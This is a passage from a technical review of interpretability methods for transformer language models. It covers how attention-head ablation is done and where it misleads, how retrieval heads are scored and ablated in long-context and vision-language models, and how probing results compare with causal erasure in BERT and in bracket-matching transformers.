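*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains what the layer 10 head does in ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to that word and lowers its logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, the earlier layers predict "love", and suppressing it raises the probability of "war". McDougall and colleagues replaced the head with a stripped-down version that could do only this, and it preserved 76.9 percent of the head's effect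 on the model's predictions. On a large sample of web text, the head improves those predictions. It looks harmful in Wang and colleagues' sentences because the word it suppresses there is the right answer.

These two heads also explain part of the self-repair, 39 percent on this task according to McDougall and colleagues. Once the name movers are gone, the model predicts "Mary" less strongly at that point, so the two heads suppress it less. The backup heads attend less to a name that the name movers have already copied, so when the name movers are removed, the backup heads attend to it more and copy it themselves.

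A head's score in a removal study may therefore depend as much on the choice of task as on the head. A positive and a negative head can also hide each other's effects. If removing a name mover weakens the heads that suppress its output, the measured drop is smaller than the name mover's contribution.

### What to put in place of a head's output

Researchers can remove a head by replacing its output with zero, its average over a set of texts, or its output on another text (resampling).

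Zero is the simplest, but it isn't neutral. Suppose one coordinate of a head's output is 5 when the subject is "Anna" and 3 when it is "Peter", and later layers read higher values as feminine. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put any replacement value $v$ on a scale where +1 is the original output and −1 is the output for the opposite case:

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}$$

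Here $m$ is the midpoint of the two values and $\Delta$ is the opposite case's value minus the original one. For a sentence about Anna, $m$ is 4 and $\Delta$ is −2.

| Replacement in the "Anna" sentence | Value | Dose $\lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | +1 |
| Average of the two | 4 | 0 |
| Output for "Peter" | 3 | −1 |
| Zero | 0 | −4 |

Zeroing this head sends a masculine signal several times stronger than "Peter" does, instead of removing the information about gender. The later layers have never received such a signal. In a sentence about Peter, zeroing would strengthen the correct signal, so removing the head would appear harmless or even helpful. A constant part like this could account for some of the asymmetry in Manna and colleagues' translation results.

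Rushing and Nanda give an example of zeroing also distorting the scale of the residual stream. They looked at the tokens where one head in a small model helped the right answer most. Zeroing the head shrank the scaling factor on all of these tokens, averaging shrank it on 98.75 percent, and resampling on 90.66 percent. Zeroing another head, in the last layer, sometimes raised the right answer's logit even where the head had been supporting that answer.

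Averaging keeps whatever is the same across the reference texts, so the choice of texts determines what the researcher removes. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences that had the same grammar as the originals but three different names, so no name was repeated. If they had averaged over the original sentences, the replacement would still have contained the information that one name is repeated, which is part of what the model needs. An average can also be a value that no single text produces, like the 4 in the example.

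Resampling always uses an output that the head really produces, but on a different text from the one the rest of the model is processing. The results vary with the donor text, so McGrath and colleagues averaged over 15 donors. If a donor contains the same information as the original text, resampling doesn't remove that information.

Ahmad and colleagues used their scale to question the idea of backups. If a component switches on when another fails, its contribution should stay about the same until the signal falls below some level, and then increase. The contribution should instead change linearly with the signal if the component always opposes it in proportion to its strength. A single removal can't distinguish the two because it provides only one point.

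Ahmad and colleagues tested this with true and false statements in four models of seven to nine billion parameters. In each model, they changed the one or two neurons that contributed most to the verdict, by different doses, and measured the contributions of later components. The dose reliably affected 68 of the 81 later components. Straight lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well, explaining 65 to 91 percent of the variation. On the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same pattern, and all seven opposed the name signal. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the apparent repair is the removal of opposition that was already there.

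This fits the suppressing heads well. It describes the backup heads less naturally, since they contribute to the right answer before the removal and more after it. Three of the ten heads didn't follow the law. Ahmad and colleagues also tested only one task in the larger models, and the straight lines hold only for doses between −1 and +1, while zeroing often falls outside that range. But in either account, the total effect of removing a head understates its direct contribution.

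### An audit of head removal

The October 2026 audit by Huang, whose five-level ranking of evidence came up earlier, examines whether zeroing single heads in GPT-2 small supports the conclusions researchers draw from it.

The first problem was in the code for removing heads. Each head in GPT-2 small produces 64 numbers. The model joins the outputs of a layer's 12 heads into a list of 768 numbers and multiplies it by the matrix $W_O$ to get the 768 coordinates that the layer adds to the residual stream. To remove a head, the code must set its 64 numbers to zero *before* this multiplication. In an existing codebase, Huang found code that zeroed 64 coordinates afterwards, when each coordinate already contains contributions from all 12 heads.

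Suppose a layer has two heads that output one number each, 2 and 3, and $W_O$ turns these into their sum and difference, (5, −1). Correctly removing the first head replaces its 2 with 0 before $W_O$ is applied, which gives (3, −3). Zeroing the first coordinate after $W_O$ gives (0, −1), which keeps the first head's contribution to the second coordinate and loses the second head's contribution to the first.

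Huang calls this a natural way to write the code, which is understandable because both lists have 768 entries and the program runs without an error. But the audit found it in only one codebase, so nobody knows how many published results it affects.

Huang measured the damage with a copying task. Each prompt lists four common words and then repeats the first three, and the model has to produce the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the scores from the faulty method had a correlation of 0.057 with the correct ones. The two methods' lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. The same would be true of two random lists about 84 percent of the time, so the faulty method was no better than guessing.

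#### Floors and ceilings

The next problem was using accuracy to measure performance. GPT-2 small got 99.5 percent of the copying prompts right, but none on a second task, adding two numbers from 1 to 20. Removing heads therefore couldn't lower accuracy on addition, however much it damaged the model. It could lower accuracy on copying, but only if the damage was large enough to make another word more likely than the right one.

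Huang therefore used the log probability that the model assigns to the right answer, in nats. On the copying task it averaged −0.83, which corresponds to a probability of about 44 percent. If removing heads lowered this to 30 percent, the right word would often still rank first, and accuracy wouldn't reflect the drop.

#### Controls

Huang split the 200 copying prompts in half, chose the top five heads on one half and measured their effects on the other. This guards against luck, because the highest of 144 noisy scores will look impressive even if no head matters. The two halves ranked the heads very similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.974.

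Huang then compared the top five with 1,000 random sets of five heads and with 1,000 sets drawn from the same layers as the top five. The table gives the average damage, in nats, from removing a single head from each set, and includes a replication on DistilGPT2, a smaller model derived from GPT-2.

| | GPT-2 small | DistilGPT2 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost on copying, top five heads | 0.412 | 0.586 |
| Cost on copying, random heads | 0.029 | 0.080 |
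| Cost on copying, other heads in the same layers | 0.051 | 0.054 |
| Cost on copying minus cost on addition, top five | 0.139 | 0.492 |
| The same difference, random heads | 0.011 | 0.023 |

In both models, removing the top five heads affected copying more than removing any of the random or same-layer sets did (p = 0.001, the smallest value possible with 1,000 draws).

It is less clear whether they affect copying in particular. In GPT-2 small, removing one of them raised the loss by 0.412 nats on copying and 0.273 on addition, so about two thirds of the damage also appeared on a task with no copying in it. The difference of 0.139 was larger than for most random sets, but not convincingly so (p = 0.078). Huang had committed in advance to one larger rerun, with 500 prompts for each task, and in it the difference shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274). In DistilGPT2, by contrast, the top five did affect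 copying specifically (p = 0.001).

Addition is an imperfect control because GPT-2 small never gets it right. A drop in the probability of the correct sum may only mean that the model has become less likely to produce a number. A task that the model can do without copying would be a better control.

The identity of the five heads also suggests that their role is general. Three are in the first layer, one is in the second and one is in the last. Wang and colleagues had identified two heads in the middle layers, layer 5 head 5 and layer 6 head 9, that find an earlier occurrence of the current word and raise the probability of whatever came after it. The copying task requires this, but neither head is in Huang's top five. This is probably because several heads do the same thing and removing one leaves the rest, while heads in the first layer affect everything that later layers receive. Huang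 doesn't claim that the top five heads do the copying.

### What a removal study should check

A researcher can test the removal code before running experiments. Huang's tests confirm that the code zeroes only the requested head's numbers and restores the original output when switched off. The study then needs a graded measure of performance, separate data for choosing heads and for testing them, and a control task.

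A head-removal experiment also needs comparison groups of heads whose removal could plausibly have had as large an effect. In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) zeroed five to ten heads at a time in two models trained to reason step by step. In the model with 1.5 billion parameters, zeroing heads associated with reasoning reduced the score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 30.0 to 26.6 percent, a difference of one problem out of 30. Zeroing heads associated with trivia questions reduced that score and the scores on three other tests to zero. In the model with seven billion parameters, zeroing the reasoning heads raised the competition score from 40.0 to 53.3 percent, and zeroing heads from the circuits of the original model, before it was trained to reason, raised it by the same amount. Without these comparisons, the small drop in the 1.5-billion-parameter model might have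 looked like evidence that its reasoning heads are specialised for reasoning.

Comparison groups can be matched on more than the number of heads. Huang also matched them by layer. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those at a similar depth to the name movers whose removal did about as much damage. Removing the 16 closest matches did not reveal the backup heads, so their method's result depended on removing the name movers in particular, not just on the amount of damage.

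To allow for compensation, a researcher should remove heads in groups as well as one at a time, and compare direct with total effects. Rushing and Nanda also recommend either not zeroing heads or keeping the scaling factor at its original value during removal. Gong and colleagues kept it fixed in one experiment, and their method then separated the backup heads from the others even better, so rescaling had not produced their result.

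Finally, a result from one model may not hold in another. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* tests whether heads that copy repeated sequences make a model worse at predicting how long people take to read each word. In one small model, tested on one set of reading times, removing the heads that copy most improved the predictions most, as expected. In two other models, one with a single layer and the other with two, the relationship was mostly reversed.

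Huang's audit meets many but not all of these requirements. It covers only two closely related models, one division of the prompts and one control task. Huang removed heads only by zeroing them and did not repeat the measurements with averages or resampling, so part of the 0.412 nats may come from putting the model in a state that never occurred in training. The audit also removes only one head at a time, so a head with a good backup would rank low however much it normally contributes.

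## Finding the heads that retrieve a fact from a long text

Huang's copying prompts were seven words long, but language models can now read 128,000 tokens or more at once. A user who gives a model a long contract may need a single sentence from it. To test whether models can find such a sentence, researchers use a task called needle in a haystack. They insert a short sentence (the needle) into a long, unrelated text (the haystack) and ask a question that only this sentence answers. Since they know where the answer is, they can also check which attention heads attend to it.

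### The copying score

In *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) used needles such as a recommendation to eat a sandwich in San Francisco's Dolores Park. Each time the model generated a token, a head got credit if the token it attended to most was in the needle and was also the token the model generated. The head's retrieval score is the share of the needle that it copies in this way:

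$$\text{retrieval score} = \frac{\text{needle tokens for which the head gets credit}}{\text{tokens in the needle}}$$

A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests for each model, with haystacks of 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and called any head above 0.1 a retrieval head. In models from four families, 3 to 6 percent of heads qualified, and 45 to 73 percent scored zero. Fine-tuned versions of a model had mostly the same retrieval heads as the original.

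When Wu and colleagues masked the 50 top-scoring heads, every model's score on the needle task fell below 50 out of 100. Masking 50 random heads lowered the scores much less. With only the strongest heads masked, a model's answer might include the sandwich but omit the park. With more masked, the model gave an invented answer, such as going to the beach.

Masking these heads hardly affected the model's performance on exam questions when it answered directly, but performance dropped when it reasoned in writing first. Wu and colleagues explain the drop by noting that written reasoning makes the model refer back to the question and to its own earlier steps.

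The retrieval score is stricter than a plain attention score because it requires a match with the model's output, but it doesn't measure what the head writes to the residual stream. The head in GPT-2 small that McDougall and colleagues studied attends to a word that earlier layers already predict and lowers that word's logit. If the word were in the needle and the model generated it anyway, this head's retrieval score would rise just as if it had helped retrieve the word.

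### When the question and the needle share no words

In many needle tasks, the question repeats words from the needle, so a model can find the sentence by matching them. *NOLIMA* (Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues, 2025) presents a test that avoids this. One needle says that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question asks which character has been to Dresden. To answer, the model has to know that the opera house is in Dresden.

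The answer, "Yuki", is still a word in the needle, but the part that relates to the question is "Semper Opera House". A head that finds the sentence through the landmark may attend to "Opera" while the model generates "Yuki". Because the two tokens don't match, this doesn't count toward the head's score.

*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (Gema, Alex and Minervini, 2026) reports that the top head's copying score fell from 0.97 on ordinary needles to 0.03 on this test. Part of such a drop can come from the formula, if it divides the credit by the needle's length. For example, if the needle has 12 tokens and the answer, "Yuki", is one of them, a head that attends to "Yuki" at the right moment scores 1/12, or about 0.08.

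### Scoring what a head writes

Gema and colleagues illustrate their alternative with two heads that attend to "Eiffel Tower" when the right answer is "Yuki". The middle row of the table follows from the other two.

| | Head A | Head B |
|---|---|---|
| Attention to "Eiffel Tower" | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Push towards "Yuki" per unit of attention | about 0 | 16.25 |
| Contribution to the logit of "Yuki" | about 0 | 1.3 |

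Any ranking by attention puts head A first, although its output from that position does nothing for the answer. Logit-contribution scoring puts head B first. For each position $j$ in the text, it takes the vector that the head writes from that position and projects it onto the direction $u$ that the unembedding uses for the answer token:

$$\phi_j = a_j\,(x_j W_V W_O)\cdot u$$

Here $a_j$ is the attention weight. The calculation is the same as for "Anna has lost", where the head's first coordinate raised the logit of "her", except that we do it separately for each source position.

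Some heads push towards a word wherever they attend, for example because the word is common. To remove this effect, Gema and colleagues subtract what an average stretch of the haystack of the same length contributes. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a text of $N$ tokens,

$$S = \sum_{j\,\in\,\text{needle}} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n}\sum_{j\,\notin\,\text{needle}} \phi_j$$

They then average $S$ over all the steps at which the model generates a correct answer token.

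In their worked example, with invented numbers, a needle of 12 tokens in a text of 3,000 contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki", and the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3 in total. Twelve tokens outside the needle therefore contribute 58.3 × 12/2,988 = 0.23 on average, and the score is 4.7 − 0.23 = 4.47. Most of the head's contribution to the logit comes from outside the needle, but the score is high because each needle token contributes about twenty times as much as a token elsewhere.

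Gema and colleagues describe the output-value part of head B as transforming "Eiffel Tower" into "Yuki". But its weights can't contain a link between the tower and a character whom the test has placed there, and other trials use other names. For the head to write the right name from the position of "Eiffel Tower" each time, an earlier layer must have carried the name to that position, which is possible because "Yuki" comes first in the sentence. Head B would then still be copying, but from the residual stream rather than from the word at that position.

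Like any measure of direct effect, the score misses heads whose output favours the answer only after a later MLP has processed it.

### Which ranking finds the heads that matter?

Gema and colleagues tested the rankings by ablating the top-ranked heads and scoring the model's answers with ROUGE-L, which compares the word sequence of an answer with that of the correct answer (1 is a perfect match). They ablated a head by replacing its query with an average query. The head still produces output, but where it attends no longer depends on the query computed for the current token.

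The table gives the results for Qwen3-8B after ablating 50 of its 1,152 heads. The intact model scored 0.401.

| How the heads were ranked | Needles used for ranking | ROUGE-L after ablation |
|---|---|---|
| Logit contribution | No shared words | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle minus attention elsewhere | No shared words | 0.148 |
| Copying score | Ordinary | 0.292 |
| Copying score | No shared words | 0.337 |
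| Random | None | at least 0.358 |

The second row uses the logit-contribution formula but replaces $\phi_j$ with the attention weight. It shows that more than half of the improvement over the copying score on the same needles, the drop from 0.337 to 0.148, comes from no longer requiring the attended word to match the answer and from comparing the needle with the rest of the text. The remaining improvement comes from measuring what the head writes.

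Logit-contribution scoring beat the copying score in all six models tested. Ablating its top 50 heads brought ROUGE-L close to zero in five models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B. Its advantage over the attention-only version was less consistent. The two methods performed about equally in two models, and in Gemma-3-27B the attention-only version did better at larger head counts. Ablating its top 20 heads lowered ROUGE-L to 0.118, compared with 0.369 for the top 20 from logit-contribution scoring.

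The exception may be due to the assumption that a head affects the answer directly. Gema and colleagues therefore repeated the ranking for Gemma-3-27B with a learned linear correction for what later layers do. The correction closed much of the gap at large head counts, but the ranking was worse at small ones, so the exception remains partly unexplained.

Another concern is that the test is circular, because ablating heads that raise the answer's logit lowers that logit. To check this, Gema and colleagues ablated the heads with the most negative scores, whose contribution to the answer comes mainly from outside the needle. The answers stayed about as good as after ablating random heads, so the source of a head's contribution matters as well as its size.

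The top heads also matter for tasks that weren't used to choose them. In Qwen3-8B, ablating 50 of them reduced accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08 on MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs. But in both Gemma models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, ablating heads chosen by the old copying score reduced MuSiQue accuracy more. Answering real questions probably requires both kinds of heads.

The results are better evidence about groups of heads than about single heads. When Gema and colleagues instead ranked the heads of two models by patching the activations of one head at a time, only two or three of the top ten were the same. This kind of patching can miss heads that have backups, such as the name movers in GPT-2 small, while ranking by logit contribution can include heads whose output later layers cancel.

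### Different heads for different tokens

An average score doesn't show when a head is active. Wu and colleagues had already noticed that some heads copied the whole needle, while others copied only the part about the sandwich or only the part about the park. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, applied the copying criterion to each generated token separately, using random strings as needles.

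In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 of the 1,024 heads met the criterion at each token, but 238 met it at least once. The overlap between consecutive tokens was 0.28, measured as the number of heads that met it at both tokens divided by the number that met it at either. Two sets of 13 heads have about this overlap if they share six.

Lin and colleagues then ran the model normally before generating each token to find the heads that met the criterion, masked those heads, and generated the token again. This lowered accuracy far more than masking the same number of heads with the best average scores. Accuracy fell from 1.0 to 0.0 as they masked up to 20 active heads per token. Some heads from the fixed top 20 began copying when others were masked, but not enough to restore the correct answer.

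They conclude that a fixed list of heads can't replace the heads active at each token. But the ablation favours the changing sets, because these are made up of heads attending to the right token at that moment, while any fixed set includes some that are idle.

Their overlap figures also suggest that a longer fixed list would contain nearly all the active heads. With a fixed list of the 100 best heads, the overlap fell to 0.12, which Lin and colleagues interpret as a sign that the list misses most of the active heads. But with an average of 13 active heads, the overlap can't exceed 13/100. If both averages cover the same tokens, the list must contain about 95 percent of the active heads. So different heads seem to be active at different tokens, but nearly all of them come from the same tenth or so of the model's heads.

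Choosing new heads at each step also makes a modest practical difference. Lin and colleagues used five heads at a time to pick out relevant passages for questions that require several facts. In Llama-3.1-8B, changing the heads at each step gave an F1 score of 0.559, compared with 0.510 for five fixed heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed heads did better (0.539 against 0.499), and in three other models the changing heads were ahead by less than 0.02.

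### Pointing and writing in models that see images

Vision-language models take images as well as text, and turn each image into hundreds of tokens. When a model gets several images and a question about one of them, it first has to find the right image. *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (Park, Yu and colleagues, 2026) studies this step with two scores, one for where a head attends and one for what its output contains.

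Park and colleagues used prompts that contained five or six photographs separated by unrelated text. A prompt might ask, for example, which of four captions described the image with a zebra. All four captions mentioned zebras, so the model had to use the image to answer. They measured each head at the last mention of "zebra". A *pointer head* attends more to the right image than to any other. A *writer head* produces output that a small trained probe can use to pick out the right image among 1,200 candidates.

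Both abilities are concentrated in a few heads. In the four main models, the best pointer head selected the right image 87 to 92 percent of the time (chance is 18 percent), and the probe on the best writer head succeeded 47 to 60 percent of the time (chance is below 0.1 percent). The 100 best pointers and the 100 best writers had only 35 to 47 heads in common, though two unrelated rankings would share about nine.

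Park and colleagues tested which heads the models use by zeroing heads' outputs while the model read the end of questions such as whether the image with a sofa also contains a bottle. They did this separately for heads on both lists, heads on only the pointer list, and heads on only the writer list. The table shows the results for LLaVA-OneVision-7B with two images, where the intact model's accuracy was 76.1 percent. Each figure is the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, from zeroing the same number of random heads.

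| Heads ablated | 5 heads | 30 heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pointers that also write | −12.3 | −21.3 |
| Pointers only | −1.1 | −13.2 |
| Writers only | −0.3 | −1.7 |

Ablating the heads that both point and write also did the most damage on average in the four main models, and ablating the heads that only write again did about as much damage as ablating random heads. Ablating the heads that only point had a modest effect that varied between models. In InternVL3.5-8B, that effect was at least as large as the effect of ablating the heads that do both, when the prompts had five or more images and the researchers ablated at least 25 heads.

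Park and colleagues conclude that the important heads are those that both point and write. But the heads on both lists are better pointers than those on the pointer list alone. They include four of the six best pointers in each of the four main models, and the researchers ablated the best pointers first. Stronger pointing may therefore explain some of the larger effect of ablating them. Comparing heads on both lists with pointer-only heads that point equally well would separate the two explanations.

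The result for writers only is easier to interpret. A probe can decode the right image from the output of these heads, but the model does about as well without them as without random heads, so there's no sign that it depends on them for this information. Other heads might carry the same information and make up for the loss.

The heads that retrieve images seem to differ from those that retrieve text. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the head that was best at pointing to images ranked 118th at finding a number hidden in text, and the head that was best at finding the number ranked 137th for images. The two tests differed in many other ways, so Park and colleagues treat this result as only suggestive.

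### Supplied information, not stored knowledge

The needle task measures how much a head helps the model retrieve information from the prompt. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) hides a passphrase of five random characters, newly generated for each test. No model can have learned it in training, so the heads that help produce it must get it from the prompt. The model gets facts wrong without a retrieval head, but the task doesn't show that the head stores those facts.

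Ablation also supports this. When Gema and colleagues ablated the heads that their method ranked highest, the models became much worse at retrieving facts from the text, but their recall of learned facts stayed close to normal. They could still identify which country a city is in, answer questions about well-known people and do simple arithmetic.

Saha Roy (2026), in *Characterize Then Distill*, found something similar in a more practical task. A model read hospital summaries and chose diagnosis codes from a list of 5,651 in its prompt. When it had to choose between two similar codes, one head gave a third of its attention to places where the model's reasoning had mentioned the other code. Blocking that attention removed the head's whole effect on the choice, while blocking its attention to other tokens removed none of it. Saha Roy could not establish exactly what the head takes from the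 earlier mention, but the head's effect depends on text already in the model's context.

A high retrieval score is therefore no evidence that a head stores knowledge. To answer the Dresden question, the model has to know where the Semper Opera House is, but the retrieval scores don't show where the model stores that fact. An MLP in an earlier layer might add "Dresden" to the residual stream at "Opera House", so that the retrieval head only has to match it with the question. Researchers have to examine a head's weights to find out whether the head itself stores such a fact.

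## Bracket depth and time horizon: information that can be read out but may not be used

Park, Yu and colleagues found heads in vision-language models from whose output a probe can identify the right image, although the models answer about as well without those heads. Such surplus information is probably common. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) showed three vision-language models pictures of simple objects and asked yes-or-no questions, such as whether a picture contained a blue sphere. Linear probes on the residual stream recovered nearly every property of the scene, including the sphere's material and the colours of background objects, which are irrelevant to the answer.

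A successful probe is therefore weak evidence that a model uses a property. Researchers can learn more by checking how much the probe could have learned on its own, and by removing the information from the model to see whether its performance drops.

### Control tasks for probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes to name each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018. They also made up a control task in which every word in the vocabulary gets a random part of speech and keeps it wherever it occurs. "Lost" might always count as a preposition, for example. ELMo's activations can't reflect these labels, so a probe has to memorise each word's label.

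| Probe | Accuracy on real labels | Accuracy on random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Hewitt and Liang call the difference selectivity. All three probes do equally well on real parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 hidden units could have got most of them right from memory. Judging by selectivity instead of accuracy can also change which layer seems to represent a property best. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Words are probably easier to identify from the first layer, which would make their labels easier to memorise.

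*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble language. "Love" is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb, but in a control task it has the same label wherever it appears, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's label. High accuracy on the control task shows that a probe can memorise, but doesn't show that it did so on the real task.

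### Erasing the information

To test use, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased a property from BERT's activations and measured how well BERT still predicted words. They trained a linear probe and removed the direction it used. For an activation $h$ and a probe with a single direction $\hat w$ of length one, this means computing

$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat w)\,\hat w.$$

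They then trained a new probe on what was left, removed its direction too, and repeated this until no probe scored more than one point above always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

Before any removal, BERT got about 94 percent of the words right. This is easy because the words were visible in its input.

| Property erased | Probe accuracy before | Commonest label | Word accuracy after erasure | After removing random directions |
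|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3 | 31.8 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 86.1 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 7.1 | 12.3 |

Probes can detect where phrases start, but when the word to be predicted is visible, BERT predicts it just as well after that information is erased. Across six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much erasing the property hurt prediction (0.085), although six properties are too few to establish much. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may have used phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since they erased information only just before the prediction. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, erasing phrase starts lowered accuracy by 0.8 points, compared with 0.3 for random directions, so BERT may use phrase starts slightly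 even at that late stage.

Erasing grammatical relations meant removing 738 directions from BERT's activations, which have only 768 coordinates, so it erased nearly everything else too. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for three properties. For two of them, removing random directions did more damage than removing the probes' directions. They then tried a method that removes only one direction per label, the difference between the average activation for that label and the average for the rest. For grammatical relations, this meant removing 41 directions. Probe accuracy fell to 14.3 percent, close to what always guessing the most common label would give, but word accuracy fell only to 79.5 percent, compared with 94.0 percent when random directions were removed. BERT does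 seem to use grammatical relations at this point, but far less than the original 87-point drop suggested.

Part of the remaining drop could come from erasing features that correlate with the probe's target. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) points out that a probe picks up such features along with the target itself, so erasing the probe's directions also erases some of them.

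Researchers can also remove too little information. Many studies delete only the direction that a probe found and take a small drop in the model's accuracy to mean that the model doesn't use the property. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, trained a new probe after such deletions, and it recovered the original probe's accuracy in every case tested. Suppose a model represents a feminine subject as (1, 1) and a masculine one as (−1, −1), and the probe reads the first coordinate. Deleting that coordinate leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), from which a new probe can read the gender perfectly. Whether the model's accuracy drops depends only on which coordinate its later layers read.

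Jiang then removed directions until linear probes failed. Two pretrained models lost 71 and 89 percent of their accuracy, compared with under 3 percent when the same number of random directions was removed. Some of the same representations had looked unused after single deletions.

### A task with a known solution

Nested brackets are a good test case because researchers know exactly what information solves the task. In "([{}])", each closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on such sequences. The basic task used 20 types of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and four harder versions used up to 40 types and 18 levels. For closing brackets at least ten positions away from their partners, the models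 chose the right type at least 98 percent of the time.

They looked for three quantities in the activations:

- the matching bracket, meaning the latest one still open
- the depth, which in the example is 1, 2, 3, 2, 1, 0 after each successive bracket
- the distance between two brackets, counted in steps through the tree of nested pairs.

A probe identified the type of the matching bracket perfectly, and the head in the second layer gave that bracket at least 98 percent of its attention. Predicted and true depth had a correlation of 0.67 in the basic model. For distance, the correlation was only 0.35 and the probe's errors were larger than if it had always predicted the average distance ($R^2 = -0.17$), so the evidence that distance can be decoded is weak.

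Sharma and colleagues then removed the depth directions from the residual stream, which did not change accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, they removed between 2 and 32 of the 64 dimensions in the basic model's residual stream.

| Dimensions removed | Accuracy lost, distance directions | Accuracy lost, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
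| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

By contrast, blocking the second layer's attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy by an average of 96.7 percentage points in the four harder versions, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position. The random position is a weak control, since all the other positions together receive less than 2 percent of the attention. But the result hardly depends on that control, because blocking attention to the matching bracket reduced accuracy to about chance. Accuracy was 4.6, 3.3, 2.2 and 2.7 percent in the four versions, and random guessing among their 20, 30, 40 and 40 types of bracket would give 5, 3.3, 2.5 and 2.5 percent.

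Activation patching located the same step. Sharma and colleagues changed the type of an opening bracket so that the model chose the wrong closing one, then restored the original activations at the closing position, one stage at a time. The model recovered none of the correct answers when they restored the activations before the second layer's attention, and all of them when they did so afterwards. They acknowledge that full recovery was guaranteed in the second case, because everything after that stage depends only on the restored activations.

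### Does the model really ignore depth?

Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are decodable but not causally necessary. Their experiments support this only for the last step of the computation, because they probed the residual stream and ablated directions in it after the final layer, when the head had already retrieved the matching bracket. Even if the head had relied entirely on depth to find the bracket, removing depth afterwards would not have changed the result.

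A head could find the matching bracket by comparing depths, because the match is always the most recent opening bracket that brought the depth to its current value.

In an appendix experiment, Sharma and colleagues removed the probes' directions from the head's queries and keys, which determine where it attends. Attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.82 for 16 and by 0.89 for 32. They therefore think the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable structure. The model can't work without this attention, so "decodable but not used" is too strong a summary of the study. It would be more accurate to say that the model doesn't need these directions *after* it has found the matching bracket.

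However, the appendix result needs its own control. Sharma and colleagues report no test of removing random dimensions from the queries and keys. Removing random dimensions from the residual stream did a lot of damage, so removing them from the queries and keys might too.

The table above also shows, puzzlingly, that removing random directions did more harm than removing the distance directions. The model may need many of its 64 dimensions to represent 20 types of bracket, and random directions overlap with all of them. Or the activations may barely vary along the distance directions, so that removing those directions changes little. Jiang found a case like this in a pretrained Mamba model, which is not a transformer. Deleting the probe's direction reduced the model's accuracy on another task by 0.02 percent, while full erasure removed almost all of its accuracy.

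Jiang's main criticism also applies here, because Sharma and colleagues don't report training new probes after the ablation, so some information about depth may have survived it. In Jiang's own experiments on bracket depth, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe could still read the depth perfectly. Those models had to output the depth itself, though, so it isn't surprising that they used it.

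Sharma and colleagues' models only had to choose the type of each closing bracket, and depth doesn't determine the type. Depth matters more for deciding whether to close a bracket, because a sequence at the maximum depth can't open another. A model might use depth for that decision without affecting the accuracy they measured.

They repeated part of the study with artificial English sentences in which a verb must agree with a subject several nouns earlier. Blocking the second layer's attention from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of four training runs. In the fourth, some of the information passed through the first layer, and the model failed only when both layers were blocked. One of the bracket models had also learned to match brackets in its first layer. Knocking out attention in only one layer could easily miss the mechanism in such a model.

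### Brackets without attention to the match

The knockout is necessary even though the attention maps in these models look very much like the textbook solution. Wen and colleagues proved in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* that a two-layer transformer can solve the bracket task at any length even if its second layer gives every position the same weight.

If the first layer labels each bracket with its type and depth, and the second layer's output-value part gives the two members of a pair opposite vectors, matched pairs cancel out in the sum. In "([]{}", the square and curly brackets cancel, leaving only the round bracket. When several brackets are still open, the sum contains one for each depth, and the following MLP picks the one at the current depth. This solution needs depth for its final step, and its attention would be completely uniform.

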